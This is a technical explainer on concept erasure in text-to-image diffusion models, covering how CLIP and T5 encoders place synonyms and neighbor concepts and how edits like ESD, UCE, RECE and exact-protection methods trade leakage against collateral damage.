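# Semantic neighborhoods of forbidden concepts in the text encoders of image generators

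## How a prompt becomes an image and what concept erasure changes

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Its text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers) or a sequence of vectors. Its generator then makes the image from random noise, guided by that embedding. Concept erasure means changing a trained model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept, the target. The target might be a living painter's style, a company's cartoon character or, in many laboratory tests, an ordinary object.

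Most erasure methods edit the generator and leave the text encoder unchanged, or "frozen". After the edit, the encoder still places other words and phrases close to the target's name, and these form the target's semantic neighborhood. The neighborhood of "horse" may include "steed", which names the same animal and should be erased with it, and "donkey", which names a different animal and should be kept. Erasure with a frozen encoder is difficult because the edit must make the generator treat these two words differently.

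### From the prompt to the embedding

Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, is old but simple in design, and *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on erasure through the text encoder, still uses it as a test model. Suppose someone gives it the prompt "a horse in a field". Its text encoder, CLIP, first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 49,000 entries. Each of these five common words is one token. The software adds start and end markers and pads the list to 77 positions.

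Each token then gets a starting vector, which the layers of a transformer (a neural network in which the vectors exchange information) revise in turn. CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), uses masked attention, so information flows only forward through the sentence. The vector at "horse" depends on "a horse" and nothing later, while the vectors at "in", "a", "field" and the end marker can all carry information about the horse. Because the concept is spread over several positions in the embedding, an edit can't remove it simply by cutting out one of them.

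The result is a table of 77 vectors with 768 numbers each. The generator gets nothing else from the prompt.

### From the embedding to the image

The generator works on a compressed picture. A separate network, the autoencoder, shrinks a 512 × 512 image to a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers per cell, and can expand such a grid back into pixels. During training, the developers add noise to the compressed version of a captioned image and train the generator to predict that noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, write the training loss as

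$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the noisy grid at step $t$, $y$ the caption, $\tau$ the text encoder and $\epsilon_\theta$ the generator.

To make an image, the generator starts from a grid of pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes part of that noise, and repeats this a few dozen times. It uses the same embedding of "a horse in a field" at every step. The autoencoder then expands the clean grid into a picture.

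It does so through cross-attention, a type of layer that sits at many points in the network:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K = W_K\,\tau(y),\qquad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ holds one vector for each location in the unfinished picture, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each location gets a query (a row of $Q$), and each token gets a key and a value (rows of $K$ and $V$). The layer compares a location's query with every key, and the softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one. The location then receives the weighted average of the values. Where a body is forming in the middle of the field, the key for "horse" may get most of the weight, so that part of the picture receives mostly the value for "horse".

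In the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ are applied to the text embeddings, and $W_Q$ is applied to the image features. The prompt affects the image only through $W_K$ and $W_V$, so they are an obvious place for a localized edit, an erasure that changes only a few weights, layers or directions.

A further operation, guidance, strengthens the effect of the prompt. At each step the generator makes one prediction with the prompt's embedding $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampling program exaggerates the difference:

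$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\right],\qquad \alpha > 1$$

The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that published the model, sets $\alpha$ to 7.5 in its example code. If an edit leaves a weak tendency to produce a horse, guidance multiplies that tendency too.

Newer generators have mostly replaced cross-attention with joint attention. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, puts the text vectors and the picture's vectors into one sequence, in which every vector can draw on every other. Text and picture keep separate weights, but the text vectors change from layer to layer as the picture develops, so only the first layer reads the embedding as the encoder produced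 it. Editing $W_K$ and $W_V$, as in Stable Diffusion 1.4, therefore has no exact counterpart here. A single vector that summarizes the whole prompt also adjusts the layers directly, along with the signal for the current step. This vector carries only coarse information, but that can include the fact that the prompt is about a horse.

### How developers train CLIP and T5

CLIP learned by matching captions to images. Radford and colleagues trained a text encoder and an image encoder together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. A batch of $N$ pairs allows $N^2$ matches between a text and an image, of which $N$ are right. Training raises the cosine similarity of the right matches and lowers that of the other $N^2-N$. Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way:

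$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Training used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, so the model had to match each caption to its own image over 32,767 others.

This training compares captions with images, never directly with each other. "Horse" and "steed" should end up close because both have to match pictures of horses. The comparison uses only one vector per caption, which the encoder takes from the end marker. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses all 77 vectors, and CLIP's training shaped the others only indirectly.

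T5, a language model from Google, learned from text alone. In the basic setup of *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the developers delete a random 15% of the tokens in a passage, put a placeholder in each gap, and train the network to write the missing words. Given "the jockey led the ___ back to its stable", the network has to use "jockey" and "stable" to recover "horse". T5 has an encoder for the damaged text and a decoder that writes the answer. Image models keep only the encoder, which gives one vector per token. Information flows through the encoder in both directions, so the vector at "horse" can also reflect the words that follow.

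Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, compared T5 and CLIP as text encoders for Google's image model Imagen. The largest T5 encoder and CLIP performed about equally on simple captions. On a harder set of 200 prompts, with unusual combinations and spatial relations, human raters preferred the images made with T5. This helps users who want a model to follow long descriptions, but it also suggests that T5 gives a generator more usable information when a prompt describes an erased concept.

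### Frozen encoders that many models share

Rombach and colleagues at first trained the text encoder and the generator together. For the released Stable Diffusion, CompVis switched to a fixed, pretrained CLIP encoder and credited the idea to the Imagen paper, in which Saharia and colleagues had frozen their encoders for simplicity. Freezing the encoder also lets developers compute the embeddings of all training captions in advance, as Esser and colleagues did for their entire dataset, so the encoder adds almost no computation while the generator trains. Reusing a pretrained encoder also lets an image model benefit from text collections far larger than any set of captioned images. In Imagen, enlarging the text encoder improved the results much more than enlarging the generator did.

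Many image generators therefore use the same few encoders. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, kept the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and added a larger one from OpenCLIP, an open re-creation of CLIP. The developer's model description on Replicate's page *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* lists three fixed, pretrained encoders. Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, reconstructed the design of Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 from its source code and found that it also uses CLIP and T5.

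| Model | Text encoders | What the generator receives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 77 vectors of 768 numbers | CompVis |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | 77 vectors of 2,048 numbers, and one vector for the whole prompt | Podell and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-G, T5-XXL | vectors for 77 CLIP tokens and 77 or 256 T5 tokens, and one vector for the whole prompt | Replicate |
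| FLUX.1 | CLIP, T5 | up to 512 vectors from T5, and one vector for the whole prompt from CLIP | Greenberg |

Developers have recently begun to use full language models as text encoders. Lumina-Image 2.0 uses Google's Gemma-2-2B, according to *oboro* (Mizutani, Matano and colleagues, 2025). Qwen-Image takes its embeddings from a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images (*DiTailed*, 2026). Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) describes a generator coupled to a vision-language model with 24 billion parameters, which the company identifies in its published code as Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct.

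Erasure research lags behind this change. Farashah and colleagues describe even generators with T5 as largely unexplored. A language model can probably connect "the animal that wins the Kentucky Derby" with a horse more reliably than CLIP can. Results from CLIP-based models may well therefore understate how many phrases lead to a target concept in current models.

### What erasure is for and where it can act

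Image models learn from large collections of pictures from the web, and they can reproduce copyrighted styles, private material and explicit content from them. Concept erasure builds a restriction on such content into the model itself. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, present it as a way to prevent such images instead of tracing them afterwards. A developer can instead retrain the model without the offending pictures, which is expensive. A filter can block certain words in prompts, but a filter for the string "horse" blocks "seahorse" and lets "steed" through. Another filter can check finished images, but someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave it out.

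Kim and Qi sort the methods partly by the component they change. Some alter the generator broadly, some alter only its cross-attention layers, and some alter the CLIP text encoder. Others leave all the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for instance by adjusting the embedding or the guidance. A common way to edit the generator is to train it to respond to the target's name as it would to a more general term, so that it treats "horse" as it would "animal".

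They define success as a prompt that includes the erased concept not producing an image typical of that concept. The definition doesn't specify when a prompt includes a concept. For example, "a steed in a field" describes a horse without using the word "horse".

### The central question

Farashah and colleagues write a text-to-image model as an encoder followed by a generator:

$$M = G \circ \tau$$

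The encoder $\tau$ maps a prompt $p$ to an embedding $z=\tau(p)$, and the generator $G$ maps $z$ and random noise to an image. The noise is independent of the prompt, so the image depends on the prompt only through $z$. Each embedding therefore has a fixed probability $h(z)$ of producing an image that shows a horse.

Erasing "horse" from the generator replaces $G$ with an edited $G'$, and $h$ with a new function $h'$. The encoder stays frozen, so every prompt keeps its embedding. For the erasure to succeed, $h'(\tau(p))$ must be close to zero for every prompt $p$ that used to give a horse, and $G'$ must still behave like $G$ for all other prompts. Nobody has a complete list of the embeddings that used to produce a horse, and the person making the edit usually starts from one or a handful of them.

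If two prompts had exactly the same embedding, no change to the generator could separate them. If their embeddings are only close, the formula allows separation, but the generator's response has to change sharply over a short distance. Experiments are needed to show whether real edits achieve this, and the answer may depend on how someone words the request for the horse.

### Five ways of asking for a horse

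The simplest way to prompt for a concept is to name it, as in "a horse in a field". The person erasing the concept already has this prompt, and success on it is weak evidence that the edit works on other prompts for the same concept.

A synonym, as in "a steed in a field", puts a different token where "horse" would be. A subtype such as "mare" or "Clydesdale" does much the same. A description, such as "a large hoofed animal with a mane that people ride", has no single word for the horse, so its meaning is spread over many positions of the embedding. Synonyms, subtypes and descriptions that refer to the target are coreferent phrases, and a complete erasure has to cover them all.

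Erasure is harder to judge when the prompt implies the concept without naming it. "A jockey at a racetrack" does not mention a horse, but most pictures of jockeys at racetracks include horses, so an unedited generator will probably add one. If a horse still appears after "horse" has been erased, the erasure has failed. The jockey and the racetrack are legitimate and should stay, so the edited generator should produce a jockey on foot at a racetrack, a scene that may be rare in its training data.

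The last way to evoke a horse is to combine parts such as hooves, a mane, a long muzzle and a saddle. Only the combination identifies a horse, so an edit that suppressed each part would also spoil images of cows, which have hooves, and lions, which have manes. Descriptions, contexts and combinations of parts all give indirect prompts, which evoke the target without naming it.

Erasing a concept also requires deciding which images show it. Farashah and colleagues assume a function that returns 1 if an image shows the concept and 0 if it does not. In practice, a classifier or a person makes that judgment. If the concept is "horse", whether a mule, a centaur or a rocking horse counts depends on the reason for erasing it.

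### Close in meaning and close in vectors

Words with similar vectors don't always have similar meanings, so a concept's semantic neighborhood is not a list of synonyms. CLIP's training probably places "jockey" near "horse" because the same photographs often go with both words, though a jockey is a person. T5's training probably places "horse" near "donkey" because both fit many of the same gaps in a text. A "palfrey" is a riding horse, but the word is so rare that an encoder may place it far from "horse". These expectations are based on how the encoders were trained, and measurements are needed to show how far they hold.

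A researcher can also measure the distance between two prompts in several ways, by comparing the single vectors that summarize them, their full sequences of token embeddings, or the keys and values that $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce from those sequences. These measures can disagree. For example, two embeddings may lie far apart in directions that $W_K$ and $W_V$ shrink almost to zero, so the difference has little effect on the image. A high cosine similarity between "horse" and another phrase suggests, but does not prove, that the generator will treat them alike.

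### Two ways to fail

Leakage means that the target still appears after erasure, usually in response to an indirect prompt. Collateral damage means that the generator can no longer draw neighbor concepts. These are distinct concepts close to the target, such as donkeys and zebras, that should survive erasure.

Avoiding only leaks or only collateral damage is easy. A generator that returns a gray rectangle for every prompt never leaks, and the original generator has no collateral damage. Farashah and colleagues define erasure as requiring both and describe a tension between them. Strong changes also affect prompts unrelated to the target, while cautious changes leave some prompts that still produce it.

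Both failures also defeat the purpose of the edit. If a prompt that describes a painter's brushwork brings back the erased style, the painter lacks the protection that erasure was meant to provide. People who chose an edit over a filter or a new model did so because they wanted to remove one concept and expected to keep everything else. A test of erasure therefore needs to use coreferent phrases and indirect prompts to detect leakage, and neighbor concepts to detect collateral damage, on the same edited model.

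## What the equations of a weight edit predict for synonyms

Researchers still compare new erasure methods with two from 2023, ESD and UCE. Both can edit the cross-attention layers, and UCE does so with a formula simple enough to work through by hand. Researchers can use it to calculate how far an edit for "horse" also moves "steed" and "donkey" without generating any images.

### ESD trains the generator away from the target

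Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion. It needs the target's name and no images. The aim is to make an image less likely the more strongly the original model connects it with the target:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the edited ones, $x$ for an image, $c$ for the target and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. For a model that predicts noise, this aim leads to a training loss, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out in full:

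$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\Big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing) - \eta\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\big]\Big)\Big\rVert^2\,\right]$$

To erase "horse", ESD first uses the edited generator to make a partly denoised picture from the prompt "horse". A frozen copy of the original generator then predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two predictions points toward a horse. ESD subtracts $\eta$ times this difference from the empty-prompt prediction and trains the edited generator to produce the result when it is given "horse". This is the guidance formula with its sign reversed, so the prompt now steers the picture away from a horse. Training takes 1,000 steps.

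The method has two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and acts mainly when the prompt contains the target's name. ESD-u trains the generator's other layers and suppresses the concept more broadly. With ESD-u, Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, the share of images in which a classifier recognized the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but its accuracy on the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. A higher $\eta$ removes more of the target and does more damage to other concepts. In a test on explicit content, values of 1, 3 and 10 removed 83%, 88% and 92% of such images and cut accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%, 14% and 34%.

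The loss contains the embedding of "horse" but nothing about "steed" or "donkey", which *CRCE* (2025) describes as ESD's key limitation. The edit still affects other words if their vectors overlap with those of the training prompt. With plain gradient descent, each row of the change to $W_K$ or $W_V$ is a combination of the training prompt's 77 vectors, so a word whose vector is at right angles to all of them would keep exactly its old keys and values. This is only approximate for ESD, because it uses Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. One of the 77 vectors belongs to the start marker. That vector is the same in every prompt, because each token in CLIP attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so ESD-x can slightly change the response to any prompt.

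In an appendix to the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues found that an erasure spreads to other wordings. They used ESD-x to erase paraphrases of "Eiffel Tower", such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then generated 100 images from prompts that named the tower. The original model drew the tower in 79 of them, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average, about half as many.

### UCE solves for the new weights directly

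Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training with a calculation. UCE takes a list $E$ of concepts to erase, each with a replacement, such as "animal" for "horse". It also takes a list $P$ of concepts to preserve. For each old key or value matrix $W_0$, it finds the new matrix $W$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i - W_0c_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_0c_j\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert_F^2$$

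where $c_i$ is the vector of a target, $c_i^*$ that of its replacement and $c_j$ that of a preserved concept. The first sum gives "horse" the key or value that "animal" had. The second holds the preserved concepts in place. The last term adds up the squared changes to all entries of the matrix, so it resists change equally in every direction. It also guarantees that a unique solution exists, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, put a weight on the second sum as well and set both weights to 0.1.

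Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution in one step:

$$W = W_0\,A\,B^{-1}$$

$$A=\sum_{i\in E} c_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{j\in P} c_jc_j^{\top}+\lambda I,\qquad B=\sum_{i\in E} c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{j\in P} c_jc_j^{\top}+\lambda I$$

If a name has several tokens, UCE uses only the last token's vector. Gong and colleagues timed UCE and ESD on the same type of graphics card, and UCE took 1.2 seconds while ESD took 3,720 seconds.

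### How far the edit moves other words

Suppose UCE erases a single concept whose vector $c$ has length one, with no preserve list. The UCE paper's own tests with objects also had no preserve list. The change to the matrix, $\Delta W = W-W_0$, then satisfies

$$\Delta W\,(cc^{\top}+\lambda I)=r\,c^{\top},\qquad r=W_0c^*-W_0c$$

The vector $r$ is the full correction, the shift that would turn the key or value of "horse" into that of "animal". Because $c^{\top}c=1$, multiplying $c^{\top}$ by the bracket only stretches it by $1+\lambda$, so

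$$\Delta W=\frac{r\,c^{\top}}{1+\lambda}$$

Any other phrase $s$ of length one therefore moves by

$$\Delta W s=\frac{\cos(c,s)}{1+\lambda}\;r$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the name itself moves $1/1.1$, or 91%, of the full correction. A phrase with a cosine of 0.7 moves $0.7/1.1$, or 64%, and a phrase at 0.3 moves 27%. (For vectors of other lengths the share is $c\cdot s/(\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda)$, so the penalty matters less when $c$ is long.)

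The formula has no place for meaning. If the synonym "steed" and the neighbor "donkey" both have a cosine of 0.7 with "horse", both move 64%. (These cosines are invented for the example, not measured in CLIP or T5.)

Splitting the phrase into two parts shows what a shift of 64% leaves behind. A phrase at cosine 0.7 is $s=0.7c+u$, where $u$ is at right angles to $c$ and has length 0.71. After the edit, the layer responds to it as the old layer would have responded to

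$$0.06\,c+0.64\,c^*+u$$

The edit replaces most of the "horse" part with "animal" and leaves $u$ unchanged. If $u$ alone carries enough information to draw a horse, "steed" will still produce horses, and a smaller $\lambda$ would not help. For the same reason, the model may still draw donkeys, because the $u$ for "donkey" holds whatever distinguishes a donkey from a horse. Equal shifts may therefore change the images by different amounts.

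The available tests fit the prediction that damage grows with closeness. In the UCE paper, recognition of the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on average, while accuracy on the other nine rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%. Those ten objects include churches, parachutes and golf balls, which have little in common. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) tested more similar concepts in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* by erasing single dog breeds. Accuracy on the retained breeds fell from 100% to 49% after UCE removed the Chesapeake Bay retriever, and to 57% after it removed the bluetick. For synonyms, *Receler* (2023) presents examples in which models edited with ESD and UCE still draw an erased object from a paraphrase.

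### Repeating the edit on what remains

UCE's solution multiplies every key and value matrix in the generator by the same product, $AB^{-1}$. When only one concept is edited, this product is invertible if the vectors of the target and its replacement have a positive cosine. An invertible matrix discards no information, so there is still some embedding for which every edited matrix produces exactly the output it used to produce for "horse". This does not establish that any prompt has that embedding.

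Gong and colleagues designed their method, RECE, to search for such embeddings and erase them too. It begins with an ordinary UCE edit. It then looks for the vector $c'$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert^2+\mu\lVert c'\rVert^2$$

where $i$ runs over all the key and value matrices. The result is an embedding that makes the edited layers respond much as the original layers responded to "horse". RECE applies the UCE formula again with $c'$ as the target, derives a new $c'$ from the newly edited weights, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. The term with $\mu$ keeps $c'$ short, because erasing a short vector changes the matrices less. Without it, Gong and colleagues saw a marked decline in images of unrelated concepts.

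For ordinary objects, one extra round was enough. Average recognition of the erased object fell from UCE's 2.6% to 0.3%, and accuracy on other objects slipped from 79.8% to 78.5%. The averages hide a large difference between cases:

| Erased object | Recognized after UCE | Recognized after RECE | Other objects after UCE | Other objects after RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 8.4% | 2.0% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
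| Garbage truck | 14.8% | 0.0% | 78.7% | 65.4% |

The more complete erasure did no harm in the church case but a great deal in the garbage truck case. Extra rounds don't always hurt neighbors. In the dog-breed tests by Shi and colleagues, RECE kept 61% and 73% accuracy on the retained breeds, compared with 49% and 57% for UCE.

RECE derives its new targets from the generator's weights, not from a list of synonyms. In the one-concept case with $\mu=0$, $c'$ is a combination of the vectors for "horse" and "animal", so erasing it does not affect any part of the vector for "steed" at right angles to both. RECE can therefore miss a synonym even when it closes the gap that the first edit left around the name.

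### Protecting a neighbor exactly

The opposite repair is to protect "donkey" by putting it on UCE's preserve list. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* that this helps but does not stop "donkey" from moving. A least-squares solution minimizes the total error, much as a fitted line passes near the data points without touching each one. If a preserved concept overlaps with the target, it has to move by a fraction of the target's shift. That fraction corresponds to the amount of overlap, measured in a way that takes the whole preserve list into account.

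Zhang and colleagues therefore make preservation a strict condition. Their method, DP ("double projections"), requires $\Delta W n=0$ for every protected vector $n$ and uses the smallest edit that still applies the full correction to the target.

An example in two dimensions shows what this can do to a synonym. Take three vectors of length one:

- the target "horse", $c=(1,\;0)$
- the protected neighbor "donkey", $n=(0.8,\;0.6)$
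- the synonym "steed", $s=(0.9,\;0.436)$

The edit has the form $\Delta W=r\,a^{\top}$, so each word moves by the share $a\cdot(\text{its vector})$ of the full correction. "Horse" must move fully, so $a\cdot c=1$ and the first entry of $a$ is 1. "Donkey" must not move, so $0.8+0.6\,a_2=0$ and the second entry is $-1.333$. For "steed" this gives

$$a\cdot s=0.9-1.333\times0.436=0.9-0.581=0.319$$

"Steed" moves only 32% of the way, although its cosine similarity to "horse" is 0.9. The table compares this edit with two milder edits of the same three words, both with $\lambda=0.1$. One has no preserve list, and the other has "donkey" on an ordinary UCE preserve list.

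| Edit | "Horse" | "Donkey" | "Steed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preserve list | 91% | 73% | 82% |
| "Donkey" on the preserve list | 81% | 14% | 36% |
| "Donkey" protected exactly | 100% | 0% | 32% |

Protecting a neighbor can reopen a synonym, and most of the loss already occurs with the ordinary preserve list.

The cause is the position of "steed", which in this example has a cosine of 0.98 with "donkey". An edit that must leave "donkey" alone can do little to a vector that points almost the same way. For any three vectors of length one, the synonym's share under exact protection is

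$$\frac{\cos(c,s)-\cos(c,n)\cos(n,s)}{1-\cos(c,n)^2}$$

If the cosine between "steed" and "donkey" were 0.72 instead, the share would be 90% and protection would do no harm. Protection does harm when a synonym resembles a protected neighbor more than would be expected from how closely each resembles the target.

Exact protection also makes the edit larger. In the example, $a$ has length 1.67. This length grows without limit as the neighbor approaches the target, so words on neither list can move further than before. If the target's vector is a combination of protected vectors, no edit meets both conditions.

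An editor who thinks of "steed" can add it to the list of concepts to erase, and the calculation will then usually apply the full correction to it too. But each matrix in Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes only 768 numbers per token as input, so an edit can satisfy at most 768 independent conditions of this kind.

### How newer edits handle the trade-off

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, exact protection erased the target object more completely than UCE's preserve list and did less damage to other objects. Recognition of the erased object fell to 0.8% on average, compared with 7.8% for UCE, and accuracy on the other objects dropped by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.7. The tests covered ten named objects and no synonyms, so they did not measure the loss in the example above.

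The theory predicts no drop, but one of 2.4 points remains. Zhang and colleagues trace it to the text encoder, which mixes a word's position and the surrounding words into its vector, so the vector for "donkey" in a real prompt is not exactly the one that the edit protects. When they applied the edit on FLUX at the embedding layers, before position and context enter, the drop was 0.6 points.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, start from the observation that a target's vector also contains structure that its neighbors need, such as the general look of a cartoon character. Their method, CARE, leaves the weights alone and adjusts the values in cross-attention while the model runs. It replaces the target's value vector $t$ with the direction

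$$d=\left(\tfrac1M B_R^{\top}B_R+\gamma I\right)^{-1}t$$

where the rows of $B_R$ are the value vectors of $M$ concepts to keep. A large $\gamma$ gives back the raw target direction, and a small one removes nearly everything that the target shares with the kept concepts. With the two-dimensional vectors above and $\gamma$ close to zero, $d$ points along $(0.6,\,-0.8)$, the same direction as $a$.

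When Snoopy was the only target, CARE did better than AdaVD, the method it modifies, on both erasure and preservation. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, CARE again preserved other concepts better, but Mickey partly reappeared. His CLIP score, which measures how well the images match his name, was 22.55 with CARE and 19.93 with AdaVD, against 26.57 in the unedited model. An unlisted synonym would have had even less protection from this effect than Mickey, who was a listed target.

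Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, blame the additive form $W_0+\Delta W$ itself, because it changes the lengths and directions of the weight vectors and the angles between them at the same time. They multiply $W_0$ by a rotation instead. In a small experiment, halving the key and value matrices barely affected pictures of a cat, but slightly rotating a whole layer changed what the pictures showed.

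A rotation preserves every distance between outputs. If the values of "steed" and "horse" start close together, a rotation that moves "horse" to "animal" therefore moves "steed" close to "animal" too. The distance between "donkey" and "horse" is also preserved, so a rotation can keep "donkey" in place only if "animal" is as far from it as "horse" was. Otherwise, the solution is a compromise between moving "horse" and keeping "donkey" in place. Rotation thus tends to erase close synonyms completely, but it may also alter close neighbors.

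### Where the linear model stops

All of these calculations treat a word as one fixed vector, but the vector at "horse" depends on the words before it. The edit shifts each version of that vector by an amount that depends on its cosine with the vector used in the edit. It also shifts the vectors at later positions that contain information about the horse, though probably by less.

Names with several tokens add another difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier still recognized golf balls in 56% of images after a UCE edit meant to erase them, though the UCE paper reported 0.8% in its own test. UCE edits only the vector at "ball", and the vector at "golf" may be enough for the model to generate a golf ball.

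If a prompt describes a horse without the token "horse", each of its vectors may have a low cosine similarity with "horse". The formula then predicts a small shift at each position, and the generator could still combine the vectors into an image of a horse.

The shares are also not probabilities. A 64% shift in the keys and values does not mean 64% fewer horses, because the softmax and the later layers are nonlinear and guidance amplifies whatever is left of the concept. The horse might vanish after a 30% shift or persist until 90%. In generators with joint attention, the calculation covers the first layer at most.

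## Measurements of how CLIP and T5 arrange concepts

The worked examples above used invented cosines. Measured cosines show that in CLIP, many real synonyms of a target are no closer to it than its neighbor concepts are.

### Distances around "dog"

*CRCE* lists the distance in CLIP's embedding space between "dog" and thirty other phrases. ChatGPT-o1, a language model, supplied the phrases. Fifteen are coreferent phrases such as "puppy" and "guide dog", and fifteen are neighbor concepts such as "cat" and "wolf". The vectors have length one, so distance and cosine similarity carry the same information:

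$$\lVert u-v\rVert=\sqrt{2-2\cos(u,v)}$$

The distance from "dog" is 0.419 for "cat" and 0.466 for "pig". "Service dog" (0.533) and "guide dog" (0.539) are both further away.

Someone erasing "dog" might hope to remove everything within a certain distance and keep the rest. That region is a sphere around "dog", and counting the phrases inside spheres of different sizes shows the problem:

| Radius | Dog phrases inside (of 15) | Other animals inside (of 15) |
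|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 3 | none |
| 0.50 | 10 | cat, pig |
| 0.54 | 14 | cat, pig, wolf, fox, dingo |
| 0.57 | 15 | cat, pig, wolf, fox, dingo, goat |

A sphere small enough to exclude "cat" covers only "family dog", "pet dog" and "pooch". It misses "puppy", which is as far away as "cat" to four decimal places. Expanding the sphere to reach "hound" also includes six animals that should stay outside it. Every radius misclassifies at least six of the thirty phrases, or five if a dingo counts as a dog.

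RealEra, an erasure method from 2024, picks random vectors from such a sphere and erases them along with the target. Random vectors are a poor substitute for synonyms because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. A random vector 0.57 from "dog" would therefore lie about $0.57\times\sqrt2=0.81$ from "hound", further than "dog" is from "hound".

Wording has a large effect on these distances. "Cat" is at 0.419 but "domestic cat" is at 0.598, though most people would draw the same animal for both. Adding one word can move the vector more than changing the animal, since "domestic dog", at 0.463, is further from "dog" than "cat" is. "Raccoon dog", a different species, is at 0.751 despite containing the word "dog". The nearest animals have short, common names, and the furthest is the "dhole", an Asian wild dog that few captions mention. Length and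 rarity probably both contribute, but thirty phrases aren't enough to separate their effects.

All thirty cosines lie between 0.72 and 0.92. If the vectors that UCE edits had the same cosines, its formula with $\lambda=0.1$ and no preserve list would shift all the listed terms by similar amounts, moving "cat" by 83% of the full correction, "service dog" by 78% and "dhole" by 65%.

*SpaceVLM* (2025) reports a more orderly arrangement in the same space. Photographs from one class of CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 everyday categories, form a compact cluster close to the prompt "A photo of a" followed by the class name, so a single cosine threshold can decide whether an image belongs to the class. But this test compares photographs with plain class names, whereas an erasure has to separate phrases from other phrases, including subtypes and paraphrases. *CRCE*'s list covers only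 one target, so its exact counts may not carry over to "horse" or "castle".

### Captions as bags of words

A bag of words records which words occur in a text but not their order. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested how close CLIP comes to this. They gave it a picture with two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", and checked which caption had the higher cosine similarity to the picture. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. CLIP was correct in 62% of cases when the captions swapped the properties of two objects, in 56% when they reversed a spatial relation, and in 61% when they reversed a verb. The benchmark has more than 50,000 cases, so CLIP's small lead over guessing is not just noise.

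Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the weakness to contrastive training. A training batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so a model can match nearly every picture to its caption without using word order. They also shuffled the words of captions in two standard datasets and tested whether several models could still find the matching pictures. Most models did only slightly worse than with the original captions.

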